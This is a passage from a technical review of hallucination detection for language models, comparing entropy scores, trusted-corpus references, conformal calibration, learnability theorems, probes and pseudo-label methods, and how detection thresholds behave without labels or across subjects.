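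false-alarm rate ≤ exp(−2mg² / (log d)²),

where d is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000. With g = 0.5 and an answer of ten tokens, the bound is 95%, which promises almost nothing. It falls below 5% only at 645 tokens. With a commercial model that reveals only its 20 likeliest tokens at each step, d is 20 and the answer needs 54 tokens.

Villani and colleagues also prove that both kinds of error vanish as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that unsupported text reaches higher entropies than supported text ever does. This is a strong assumption, because a supported sentence can also start with a very uncertain token.

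To test the bounds, they made artificial answers by drawing tokens at random from the pools. Both error rates were around 30% to 40% at ten tokens and fell below 0.1% at 1,000. The real answers had a median length of 4 to 15 tokens, depending on the data set. The random draws were also independent, so this experiment couldn't show what happens when the independence assumption fails.

### Eighty experiments

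The main test combined ten models with eight question-answering data sets, usually with 500 answers for each pair. Six were open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and four came from OpenAI. A judge model compared each answer with a known correct answer, so "hallucinated" here means wrong, not unsupported. Hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 78%, with a median of 27%.

For each pair, Villani and colleagues drew one entropy curve for the right answers and another for the wrong ones. They measured the largest vertical gap between the two curves (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance), and the median was 0.10. So in a typical experiment, the share of tokens below any given entropy differed by at most 10 percentage points between right and wrong answers.

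Detection was weak because the difference was so small. The median AUROC was 0.653, and individual results ranged from 0.499 to 0.792. Mean entropy alone had a median of 0.652, so the curve and the maximum added very little. Villani and colleagues also compared 44 versions of the formula on the same experiments, and the published one ranked first, which may explain part of this small advantage. However, the score matched several methods that require ten extra answers to each question. One of them, kernel language entropy, measures how much those answers differ in meaning and also had a median of about 0.65.

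Labels made almost no difference. The median AUROC was 0.653 whether or not a judge had removed the wrong answers from the reference. The unlabelled reference scored higher in 79% of the comparisons, though typically by less than 0.001.

The same answers served as both the reference and the test. This probably didn't inflate the unlabelled result much, because each answer was only a small part of the pool and no labels affected the curve. But it means the reference always came from the same model and data set as the answers being tested. A company that builds its reference from last year's questions wouldn't have that advantage.

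### What errors in the reference do

A short calculation shows why the wrong answers barely move the curve. Let F₁ be the curve for hallucinated tokens and γ their share of the pool. The pooled curve is a weighted average,

F_γ = (1 − γ)F₀ + γF₁, so F_γ − F₀ = γ(F₁ − F₀).

The largest error is therefore γ times the distance between the two curves. With the median figures, this is about 0.27 × 0.10 = 0.027, which is approximate because it multiplies two medians and treats the share of wrong answers as the share of tokens. The bound that Villani and colleagues prove doesn't use the distance, so it would allow an error of 0.27, ten times as large.

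They also tested contamination directly by replacing up to half of a clean reference with tokens from hallucinated answers. Replacing half changed the median AUROC from 0.6531 to 0.6533.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this doesn't show that a threshold can be set without labels. Any rising curve preserves the order of the means and the order of the maxima. If the score used only the mean, every such curve would give the same AUROC, however contaminated the pool was. Because the score uses both the mean and the maximum, the curve affects only how much weight each one gets.

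Contamination of the reference has little effect on the curve because right and wrong answers have similar entropies, which also makes the wrong answers hard to detect. A better score would separate them more clearly, but errors in the reference would then matter more.

The effect on a threshold can be large. Without labels, the obvious rule is to flag any answer that scores above 95% of the pool. If the pool contains only supported answers, the false-alarm rate is 5%. The table shows what happens when 27% of the pool is unsupported, assuming the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread.

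| AUROC of the score | Reference | False-alarm rate | Unsupported answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | supported answers only | 5% | 14% |
| 0.65 | 27% unsupported | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.90 | supported answers only | 5% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 27% unsupported | 0.3% | 18% |

The weak detector loses little because it performed poorly to begin with. The strong one goes from catching more than half of the unsupported answers to catching fewer than a fifth. The rule flags 5% of answers like those in the pool, where 27% are unsupported, so even a perfect detector would catch fewer than a fifth of them. Setting the threshold at a percentile of unlabelled outputs fixes how many answers the detector flags, but the right number depends on the prevalence of unsupported answers, which is unknown without labels. Villani and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a ROC curve on held-out answers, which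 also requires labels.

No reference of this kind helps with confident errors. If a model misreads a sales report and gives the wrong figure a probability of 0.99, the entropy at that token is close to zero and the answer looks normal. Villani and colleagues accept that no test based on the distribution of entropies can tell right answers from wrong ones when both have the same distribution.

### A trusted body of text

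A reference made of trusted text avoids contamination because people have already checked the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reference to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another.

Their method first computes an embedding for every sentence in the trusted collection. For each sentence it also stores the step to the next one, meaning the next sentence's embedding minus its own. To score a new pair of sentences, the detector looks up as many as ten stored sentences that are close to the first sentence of the pair. It averages their steps, giving closer sentences more weight, and measures how much the steps vary. Each embedding has 1,024 coordinates, so the result is an expected step μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for every coordinate i. If the actual step is D, the score is

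ζ = (1/k) Σ |Dᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ,

where the sum covers the k = 50 coordinates in which the actual and expected steps differ most.

Suppose there are only two coordinates, with expected steps of 0.2 and −0.1 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.1. An actual step of 0.3 and 0.0 is two standard deviations from the expected value in the first coordinate and one in the second, so ζ is 1.5. Using the standard deviations adapts the score to the subject. The same departure from the expected step scores higher after a standard legal phrase with one usual continuation than after a vague sentence with many possible continuations, because the stored steps vary less after the legal phrase.

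The detector has two thresholds. It treats a pair as supported if ζ is below the lower one and as unsupported if ζ is above the upper one, and it gives no verdict in between. A reader can also look up the stored sentences behind a verdict, which isn't possible with a score based on entropy.

Kersting and colleagues tested this on the 2016 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations. A large model wrote 1,000 questions from passages in the code, a smaller model answered them without seeing the passages, and the large model judged the answers. The mean ζ rose from 1.23 for supported answers to 1.35 for partly supported answers, 1.42 for unsupported answers and 1.58 for answers that contradicted the code. With thresholds of 0.85 and 1.55, the detector classified half the cases, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 78%.

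These figures are less impressive than they look. After Kersting and colleagues left out the partly supported answers, 714 of the remaining 829 (86%) were unsupported or contradicted, so flagging all 829 would have given a precision of 86% and an F1 score of 93%, compared with the detector's F1 score of 84%. If the half that received a verdict had the same mix as the whole, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 42% of the supported answers. A simple comparison using the cosine distance between each answer and the closest pair of sentences in the code reached an F1 score of about 86% when it gave verdicts on the same share of answers.

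In an easier test, a model rewrote the second sentence of pairs from the code, either keeping the meaning or changing it sharply. ζ had an AUROC of 0.984, but the original pairs were still in the collection, so the detector could compare each rewritten sentence with its original. Comparing the new step with only the closest stored step did as well (0.986), which suggests that the averaging and standard deviations did not improve the ranking.

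Kersting and colleagues argue that their thresholds are more stable than cut-offs based on plain distance, because similar values worked for the regulations and for a collection of literature. But within the regulations, the best upper threshold for giving a verdict on half the cases was 3.75 for the rewritten sentences and 1.55 for the model's answers. The researchers also used labelled pairs to tune the number of neighbours, the maximum distance and k.

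The method also inherits the weaknesses of its embeddings. In an example from Kersting and colleagues, a long sentence says that funding "may be available". Changing this to "may not be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 for "may very well be available".

Another problem for a RAG system is that the detector should check whether the retrieved passages support an answer, while the reference covers the wider collection. The collection may support an answer that the retrieved passages do not. A conclusion that follows from two retrieved passages may also look unusual because no sentence in the collection states it.

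### Percentiles from 25 ordinary prompts

The reference can also be much smaller. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to continue 25 ordinary prompts on subjects such as politics, science and sport. Each continuation was 60 tokens long, which gave about 1,500 hidden states in total. Korun grouped these into clusters and used percentiles of the reference states as cut-offs. For example, a token counted as a "coverage gap" if its hidden state was less similar to the nearest cluster centre than 75% of the reference states were.

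Korun wrote 45 further prompts to provoke three kinds of failure. Some were nearly empty ("It is"), some were ambiguous ("She picked up the bat and"), and some combined technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together. On average, the cut-offs put only 18.5% of tokens in the intended category and left about 47% in no category. The three kinds of prompt produced nearly the same mixture of categories. Nobody labelled the resulting text, so the experiment tested whether the detector could recognise the type of prompt, not whether it could recognise hallucinations.

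The 18.5% had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points over 20 runs. But Korun varied only the continuations of the test prompts and generated the reference text once. The experiment doesn't show how far the cut-offs would move with another 25 prompts, which someone choosing a threshold would need to know.

The cut-offs could move a good deal. If all 1,500 tokens were independent, the share of ordinary tokens below a 25th-percentile cut-off would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If tokens from the same prompt were so alike that each prompt counted as one observation, the standard error would be 8.7 points. The true figure should lie between the two. The dependence matters in Korun's results, where tests that treated tokens as independent found significant differences 4 to 16 times as often as tests that used one value per prompt. In one comparison, the first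 kind of test found a significant difference in 80% of runs and the second in 5%.

The entropy pools have the same problem, because their thousands of tokens come from at most 500 answers. Villani and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between right and wrong answers in 72 of their 80 experiments, but they too tested pooled tokens as if each were a separate observation.

### A reference known to be free of errors

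Li and colleagues instead use labels to remove contamination. They keep only questions that the model answered correctly at least 18 times out of 20 in the calibration set. Their method then combines several existing scores, most of which measure how much the 20 answers disagree with one another.

For each score, the detector computes the new question's rank p-value against the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration questions, the lowest possible value is about 0.001. The detector sorts the p-values from its K scores in ascending order, q₁ to q_K, and flags the question if, for any j,

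qⱼ ≤ (j/K) · α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)].

Here α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The sum in the denominator makes the rule stricter to allow for scores that depend on one another, and ε is a safety margin for an unlucky calibration set.

With five scores, α = 10% and no safety margin, the five cut-offs are 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. Suppose a question has p-values of 0.012, 0.015, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.45. The lowest is above its cut-off of 0.009, but the second lowest is below its cut-off of 0.018, so the detector flags the question. One very unusual score can trigger a flag, and so can several moderately unusual ones. With a context of 19 sentences, this rule could never flag a question, because the lowest possible p-value would be 0.05, which is above all five cut-offs.

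The false-alarm guarantee is stronger than that of an ordinary rank p-value, which holds only on average over many reference sets. If the calibration set is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ that particular set gives a false-alarm rate of at most α on new questions that come from the same source and that the model answers reliably. The required size depends on α, δ, ε and K, but not on the model or on what its errors look like.

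A strong guarantee needs more than 1,000 calibration questions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper. With 1,000 questions, five scores, α = 10% and δ = 10%, their condition requires ε to be about 2.8. This makes every cut-off nearly four times as strict, so the lowest p-value would have to be about 0.002 instead of 0.009. In the earlier version's experiments, they adjusted the cut-offs empirically until the false-alarm rate met the target, so those detection rates don't show how the rule with the guarantee would perform.

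In the published version, Li and colleagues report that the method caught between 72% and 90% of the error-prone questions at a false-alarm rate of 10%, depending on the model and data set. Across all experiments, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for a simple average of the scores. The combination helps mainly by protecting against the choice of a bad score, since the worst one averaged only 0.689.

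These figures are much higher than the 0.653 for the Calibrated Entropy Score, but the two tests aren't comparable. Li and colleagues classify questions, not single answers, and they use the same 20 answers both to label a question and to score it. If 18 of the 20 agree with the right answer, they will usually agree with each other, so the supported group is almost guaranteed to be consistent. A question the model gets right 15 times out of 20 counts as error-prone, even if the answer a user sees is correct.

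The method needs labelled examples of reliable answers but not of errors, so a new kind of error doesn't make the calibration set out of date. If the set includes a few errors by mistake, they will usually have high scores, which raises the p-values of new questions and makes false alarms less likely. It also makes the method miss more errors, and the guarantee doesn't limit misses.

Collecting reliable answers still takes work. In the earlier version, data sets of about 8,000 and 10,000 questions yielded between 2,500 and 3,700 that qualified. A company that summarises its own contracts has no existing correct answers to compare the summaries with. To build a calibration set of 1,000 supported summaries, someone would have to check well over 1,000 summaries against the contracts and discard any with errors.

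## The view that labelled errors are needed

A set of checked, reliable answers can be enough to limit false alarms, but some researchers argue that a detector also needs labelled errors. They base this partly on a theorem about learning from correct examples and partly on tests in which trained detectors outperform untrained ones.

### Learning from correct statements alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove the theorem in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where a hallucination is a false statement. They start from a numbered list of candidate "languages", each the set of statements that would be correct in some possible world. One of these sets, K, contains the statements correct in the actual world, but the detector doesn't know which set it is. The model hallucinates if G, the set of all statements it can produce, contains anything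 outside K.

The detector receives correct statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every statement in K eventually appears. At each step it can look up whether particular statements belong to G or to any of the candidate languages, and then gives a verdict on G. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdicts are right from some point onwards. It doesn't have to identify that point, and its memory and computing time are unlimited.

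Even with these advantages, the task can be impossible. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, G contains all of them, and K is either all of them or some finite set. The model hallucinates only if K is finite. Take any detector that gets every finite case right, and feed it examples as follows:

1. Show it the number 1 over and over. These examples fit K = {1}, so it must eventually report a hallucination.
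2. Then show it the number 2 over and over. The examples so far fit K = {1, 2}, so it must report a hallucination again.
3. Continue in the same way with 3, 4 and so on, moving to the next number after each report.

Every whole number eventually appears, so this is a valid sequence of examples for the case in which K contains every whole number and the model never hallucinates. But the detector reports a hallucination at least once for every new number, so it never settles on the right answer. No finite run of correct examples can show whether the model hallucinates, because any such run is consistent with both a finite K and an infinite one.

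This argument goes back to E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied whether a learner can work out which language its examples come from. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists for a collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify each language in it. A learner that has identified K can check each statement in G against it. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify K. It drops any candidate that lacks a statement it has seen, which eventually removes every candidate that doesn't contain all of K. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that candidate were a model's output. The detector eventually reports a hallucination for any candidate larger than K, so the first candidate left on the list is K.

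Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a collection is identifiable exactly when each language L in it has a finite "tell-tale" set T of its own statements, such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. In the example above, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite T is itself a smaller candidate.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a different collection, in which language i contains all the multiples of i, and they state that no detector exists for it. This is a mistake, although it doesn't affect the theorem. The single number i is a tell-tale for language i, so a learner can take the smallest number it has seen as its guess for i. If K is the even numbers, the guess is right once 2 appears. Whether correct examples are enough therefore depends on which possibilities the detector has to tell apart.

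### What labelled errors change

Suppose the detector now receives every possible statement, one at a time, each labelled correct or incorrect. It reports a hallucination if a statement labelled incorrect is in G. Any error in G eventually arrives with its label, so the detector finds it, and if G contains no errors, the detector never reports one. In the whole-number example with K = {1, 2}, it reports a hallucination as soon as 3 arrives labelled incorrect. This method works for every collection that the theorem covers.

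The proof is less encouraging than the result because its detector only looks up errors that someone has already labelled, whereas a useful detector has to recognise new ones. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors are needed and whether some of the labels can be wrong. They also call labelled errors "fundamentally necessary", but their theorems show only that labelled errors are enough and that correct examples alone often aren't. Some other kind of information might also be enough.

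Pairs of conflicting statements are one alternative. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that is told that exactly one statement in each pair is correct, but not which one. If the data contain no mistakes, such pairs are less useful than correct statements. Suppose the correct statements are either all those on list A or all those on list B, and the lists don't overlap. A single correct statement shows which list is correct, but no number of pairs with one statement from each list can. Pairs can have an advantage when the data contain mistakes, because some collections can be identified from pairs despite any finite number of bad ones, but can't be identified from correct statements if even one false statement is mixed in. These results are somewhat relevant to detectors that sample several answers and look for disagreement,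 although two conflicting answers can both be wrong.

### When the context is known

The theorem concerns a detector that has to infer from examples what is true. A detector of unsupported text can read the context, so if the context is a company's sales report, it doesn't have to work out which of many possible reports is the right one. In the theorem's terms, it has been given the language K and can check statements against it. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out detectors that compare an answer with a supplied text. Karbasi and colleagues left prompts out of their model. They expect their results to extend to models with prompts, but a prompt that contains the evidence changes the task from finding out what is true to finding out what follows from the evidence.

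Defenders of labels can reply that a detector also has to learn what "supported" means. A detector that saw only contexts paired with sentences they support, and knew nothing else, might never be able to rule out that every context supports every sentence. This is a fair point about a detector with no prior knowledge, but real detectors start from a language model, an embedding model or an entailment model, which already contains a good deal of information about what follows from what. Some of that information came from labels, since entailment models learn from labelled contradictions and the training of a judge model may have included human feedback on its errors. So a detector that needs no new labels for its task can still depend on the labels used to train the model it starts from.

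The theorem also concerns whether a model ever produces an error. Current models almost certainly do, and users want to know whether a particular sentence is an error. In the same framework, a detector can judge any single sentence in the limit from correct examples alone. It treats the sentence as an error until the sentence appears among the examples, which it eventually will if it is correct. This would be useless in practice because the wait could be arbitrarily long, but it shows that the impossibility comes from having to judge all of a model's possible outputs at once.

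### Why supported text cannot fix the miss rate

A weaker version of the argument does apply to detectors that have access to the context. Suppose the scores of supported sentences are normally distributed with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A threshold of 0.40 then gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The table shows two possible distributions for the scores of unsupported sentences, both normal with the same standard deviation.

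| Unsupported sentences | Mean score | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly off-topic additions | 0.50 | 5% | 5% |
| Mostly small changes of detail | 0.32 | 5% | 91% |

The threshold and the false-alarm rate are the same in both rows because they depend only on supported text. The miss rate depends on the errors. A million more supported sentences would give a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate but would not show which row is closer to reality.

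Unlabelled outputs help a little. With prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate a, the share of all sentences that the detector flags is

flagged share = (1 − π)a + πr.

Suppose the false-alarm rate a is 4.8% and the detector flags 5.7% of sentences. It could be that 20% of the sentences are unsupported and the detector catches 9% of them, or that only 1% are unsupported and it catches 95%. The detector is nearly useless in the first case and very good in the second, but without labels the two cases look the same. The full distribution of scores contains more information than the flagged share, for instance if it has a second peak. Estimating a miss rate from the distribution still requires an assumption, such as that unsupported sentences never score in some range where supported ones do.

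Research on detecting unfamiliar data has reached similar conclusions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that learning to detect data from unknown classes is impossible in some settings, and gives conditions under which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that it can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap. A detector can learn the difference if a fixed minimum distance separates the two. The view that a response should resemble its context relies on much the same assumption, which fails when an error changes only a small detail.

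Each of the other label-free scores also depends on an assumption about errors. The gap between a sentence's probability with and without the context works if the context barely raises the probability of unsupported sentences. Entropy works if the model is less certain when it produces unsupported text. These assumptions may often be true, but measuring how often requires labelled errors.

### What labels add in practice

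Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, tested detectors with and without labels on the same answers. SIRIN is a toolkit of uncertainty scores, probes and judge models. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote the answers from passages in SQuAD 2.0.

| Detector | Use of task labels in the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncertainty scores | none | 0.588 to 0.674 |
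| Combined uncertainty score | to choose its components | 0.690 |
| Three probes | training | 0.740 to 0.784 |
| Two small text classifiers | training | 0.737 and 0.777 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, prompted | none | 0.636 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, fine-tuned | training | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, prompted | none | 0.846 |

The clearest evidence for labels comes from comparing Qwen3-4B as a judge with and without fine-tuning, because nothing else differs. On RAGTruth, fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 0.761 to 0.935 for question answering, from 0.642 to 0.918 for summaries and from 0.790 to 0.934 for data-to-text writing. A higher AUROC means fewer false alarms for users. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, catching 80% of unsupported answers means flagging about 58% of supported ones at an AUROC of 0.674, but about 23% at 0.870.

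The last row of the table is evidence against this view. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had no labels for the task but did better than every probe on SQuAD 2.0. On RAGTruth, it scored slightly higher than the best probe on two tasks (0.888 against 0.880, and 0.868 against 0.853) and slightly lower on summaries (0.820 against 0.828). A more capable judge can therefore replace many of the labels, but not all of them, since the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge did better than GPT-5.4-mini on every task.

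The uncertainty scores are also only some of those possible without labels. Parchiev and colleagues report the three from the toolkit that performed best, one of which is the method from *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. None of the three compares the answer's probability with and without the passage. Parchiev and colleagues also chose the threshold for every detector, including these three, using labelled training data rather than the context.

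In another experiment they set the cut-off without labels, by withholding the most suspicious 20% of a system's answers. The system answered questions using a record of past conversations. The share of correct answers among the rest rose from 62.4% to 71.7% with a trained probe and to 68.8% with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, while a perfect ranking would have given 78.0%. When they repeated this with two other memory systems, the judge did better than the probe. On one of them, the probe didn't improve accuracy (50.0%, compared with 50.2% when nothing was withheld).

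Training a score on labels doesn't always provide a usable threshold either. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes on the hidden states of a separate model that only reads the response. They reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, but the paper warns that anyone whose data have a different prevalence of errors must set their own threshold. Part of the AUROC also comes from recognising the task, because data-to-text outputs contain errors much more often than the others do. Computing the AUROC within each of the three tasks and averaging the results lowers the best figure from 0.894 to 0.859.

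### Labels that work for one data set

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* by Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reports a larger gap between labelled and unlabelled detectors. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. They gave each model ready-made right and wrong answers rather than having it write its own, and the detectors used its hidden states. A logistic regression probe had an average AUROC of 0.952, and averaging probes from five layers raised this to 0.954. The methods that needed no training scored between 0.500 and 0.660.

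To find out what the probe had learned, Lee and colleagues calculated the average hidden state for wrong answers, μ₁, and for right answers, μ₀. The difference between them,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

is a direction in the space of hidden states. Scoring each answer only by its position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the hidden states and kept everything else, the AUROC fell to 0.499, the same as guessing. Most of what separates right from wrong answers is therefore a shift of the average, which labels make easy to find.

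But the direction is different in each data set. The cosine similarity between the directions from two data sets averaged about 0.12, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. For two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories, it was about 0.85. The average shift along a data set's own direction was about 1.5 standard deviations. If the hidden states were equally spread in every direction, the shift along another data set's direction would be only 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18 standard deviations, and a detector using that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.55. The spread isn't equal, so this is a rough figure.

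Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, and say that a probe can adapt quickly to a new kind. But with 500 labelled examples from the new data set, the average AUROC for one of the models was 0.703, less than half of the way from guessing (0.5) to the 0.931 reached by probes trained fully on that data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) is also about poor performance on new kinds of data.

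The direction also failed to carry over from ready-made answers to ones that the model wrote itself. In a small test with one model and 817 examples from TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.943 for the probe on ready-made answers and 0.477 for the direction on the model's own answers. Labels from an existing benchmark may therefore be of little use for detecting the errors a model makes in service, so someone would have to label those errors too.

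### A few labels and many unlabelled outputs

Labelling thousands of outputs for every new task would be expensive, but a small number may be enough if unlabelled outputs supply the rest. Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, use 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other question-answering data sets. Their detector adds a single learned vector to the model's hidden states at one layer, which changes the states in all later layers. The training adjusts this vector until the final states of true answers cluster around one point, μ_T, and those of false answers around another, μ_F. For a new answer with final state r, scaled to length 1, the estimated probability that it is true is

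exp(κ μ_T·r) / [exp(κ μ_T·r) + exp(κ μ_F·r)],

where κ controls how tight the clusters are.

The detector then uses these clusters to predict labels for the unlabelled answers. It adds the 128 most confident predictions to the labelled examples and trains again. On TruthfulQA, about 95% of these predictions were right, and the second round of training raised the AUROC from 0.809 to 0.842. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

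| Data set | Best method without training labels | 32 or 64 labelled answers | All training answers labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.714 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.802 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.771 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 0.627 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

A few dozen labels gave most of the benefit of labelling everything. The first column also overstates how well the methods without labels would work in practice, because a different method was best on each data set. Perplexity did best on TruthfulQA but scored 0.526 on SciQ and 0.503 on NQ Open, and without labels nobody would have known where to use it.

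Park and colleagues used more than 32 labels, since they also used 100 question-answer pairs for validation. The labels came from an automatic comparison with a reference answer, and the questions had no supporting passages, so the results concern whether answers are true, not whether a passage supports them. The method also takes the expected share of false answers from the labelled examples. If half of all answers are false, the share in a random sample of 32 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so an unlucky sample could make many of the guessed labels wrong.

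### Using the model's confidence as a label

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, replace human labels altogether. Their method, IRIS, asks a model to check a statement step by step and then give the probability that it is correct. This probability serves as a provisional label, or pseudo-label. A small network learns to predict it from the hidden state at the end of the model's reasoning. Because some pseudo-labels are wrong, the training target is a mixture,

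t = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ,

where ỹ is the pseudo-label, ŷ is the network's current prediction and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives a false statement a probability of 0.9, but the statement's hidden state resembles those of other false statements and the network predicts 0.3. With β = 0.8, the target is 0.78. The mixture gives the network some room to disagree with the model.

Srey and colleagues report accuracy, the share of statements that the method classifies correctly, so the figures below aren't comparable with an AUROC. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network when trained on true labels. All three columns are for Llama-3.1-8B.

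| Data set | Asking the model directly | IRIS | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 85.4% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 | 63.7% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| HELM | 60.2% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

Pseudo-labels were nearly as good as true labels on the True-False statements, most of which the model could already judge. They fell further behind on the other two sets, where the model made more mistakes. This is expected, because a confident mistake by the model becomes a confident wrong label. When Srey and colleagues trained IRIS on one topic and tested it on another, its accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points on average.

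A detector can score high accuracy while detecting very little. On one of the five subjects in HaluEval2, IRIS and two networks trained on true labels all scored exactly 93.2%, most likely because all three put every statement in the same, much larger class. IRIS also tests whether statements are true, rather than whether a passage supports them. The model's probability that a passage supports a sentence could be used as the pseudo-label instead, but Srey and colleagues did not try this.

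Both methods get around the theorem by giving the detector guesses about which statements are errors, alongside or instead of known errors. How well this works depends on how often the guesses are wrong. Measuring either method's miss rate requires true labels, and more of them than training does. If 16 of 32 labelled answers are unsupported and the detector misses three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 7% to 43%. With 100 unsupported answers and 19 misses, the interval narrows to 13% to 28%. Finding 100 unsupported answers would mean checking about 200 of the smallest Llama 2 model's answers to RAGTruth's questions, but almost 2,300 of GPT-4's.

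## Whether thresholds hold across subjects and tasks

Someone who has measured a detector's error rates on one kind of text has to decide whether to trust its threshold on another. A legal assistant may start getting questions about tax, and a tool built to summarise news may end up summarising meetings. Those who set thresholds from the context expect each new context to correct the threshold. A pooled reference gives every subject the same cut-off. Defenders of labels would label new examples for each subject.

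### Two subjects and one cut-off

Suppose a detector's scores in subject A follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for supported sentences and 1.5 for unsupported ones. In subject B, every score is 2 higher, perhaps because the subject uses rarer words. The AUROC is 0.86 in each subject, because the shift doesn't change the order of scores within a subject. In an equal mixture of the two subjects, the AUROC falls to 0.77, because many supported sentences from B score higher than unsupported sentences from A.

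The effect on a threshold is much larger. In A, a cut-off of 0.75 flags 23% of supported sentences and misses 23% of unsupported ones. In B, the same cut-off flags 89% of supported sentences and misses almost no unsupported ones.

Suppose instead that the detector sets its cut-off 0.75 above the mean score of the context's sentences, and that this mean is 0 in A. The result in B depends on how much higher this mean is there.

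| Rise in the context's mean from A to B | Cut-off in B | False-alarm rate in B | Miss rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 89% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 60% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4% | 60% |

Context calibration repairs the threshold only if the context's scores shift as much as those of supported responses. This assumption needs testing, but AUROC is a poor test of it. If the context's mean score rises by only 1, subtracting that mean from every score raises the AUROC of the mixture to 0.83, most of the way back to 0.86, but the false-alarm rate in B is still 60%.

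### Mixed subjects and altered answers

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found a similar fall in real scores. They studied three statistics that need no training, including these two:

- The hidden score measures how widely a text's hidden states spread out. For m tokens it is (1/m) Σ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the m × m table of dot products between the tokens' hidden states.
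- The attention score is the average logarithm of the attention weight that each token puts on itself, taken over all tokens and all heads in a layer.

Higher values are meant to indicate errors. Yeats and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read ready-made answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. They made wrong answers by changing the number. The table gives the AUROC for the largest errors, such as a product off by 100 or more.

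| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The hidden score was close to guessing on the counting questions even before mixing. But its average over the three separate subjects is 0.71, and the attention score's is 0.75, so mixing lowered both by about 0.15. Part of this loss may come from the choice of layer. Yeats and colleagues report the best layer for each column, and choosing it requires labels. The best layer was near the end of the network for multiplication and in the middle for the other two subjects, but the mixed set has to use one layer for all three.

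To remove the shift between subjects, they compared each answer with altered versions of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer and computed the statistic for each of the six results. If these have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the normalised score of the original answer is

f* = (f − μ) / σ.

Suppose a correct product scores 10 and its altered versions average 11, while a correct date scores 20 and its altered versions average 21, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The correct answers' raw scores differ by 10, but their normalised scores are both −2. With all three subjects mixed, normalisation raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

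This is good evidence that a reference made for each case can cancel a shift between subjects. But the reference is very different from a context's sentences. It consists almost entirely of wrong answers, so a correct answer stands out by scoring lower than its neighbours. It also shares the question and the exact wording of the answer, so nearly everything that varies between subjects cancels out, whereas a response sentence and a context sentence have much less in common.

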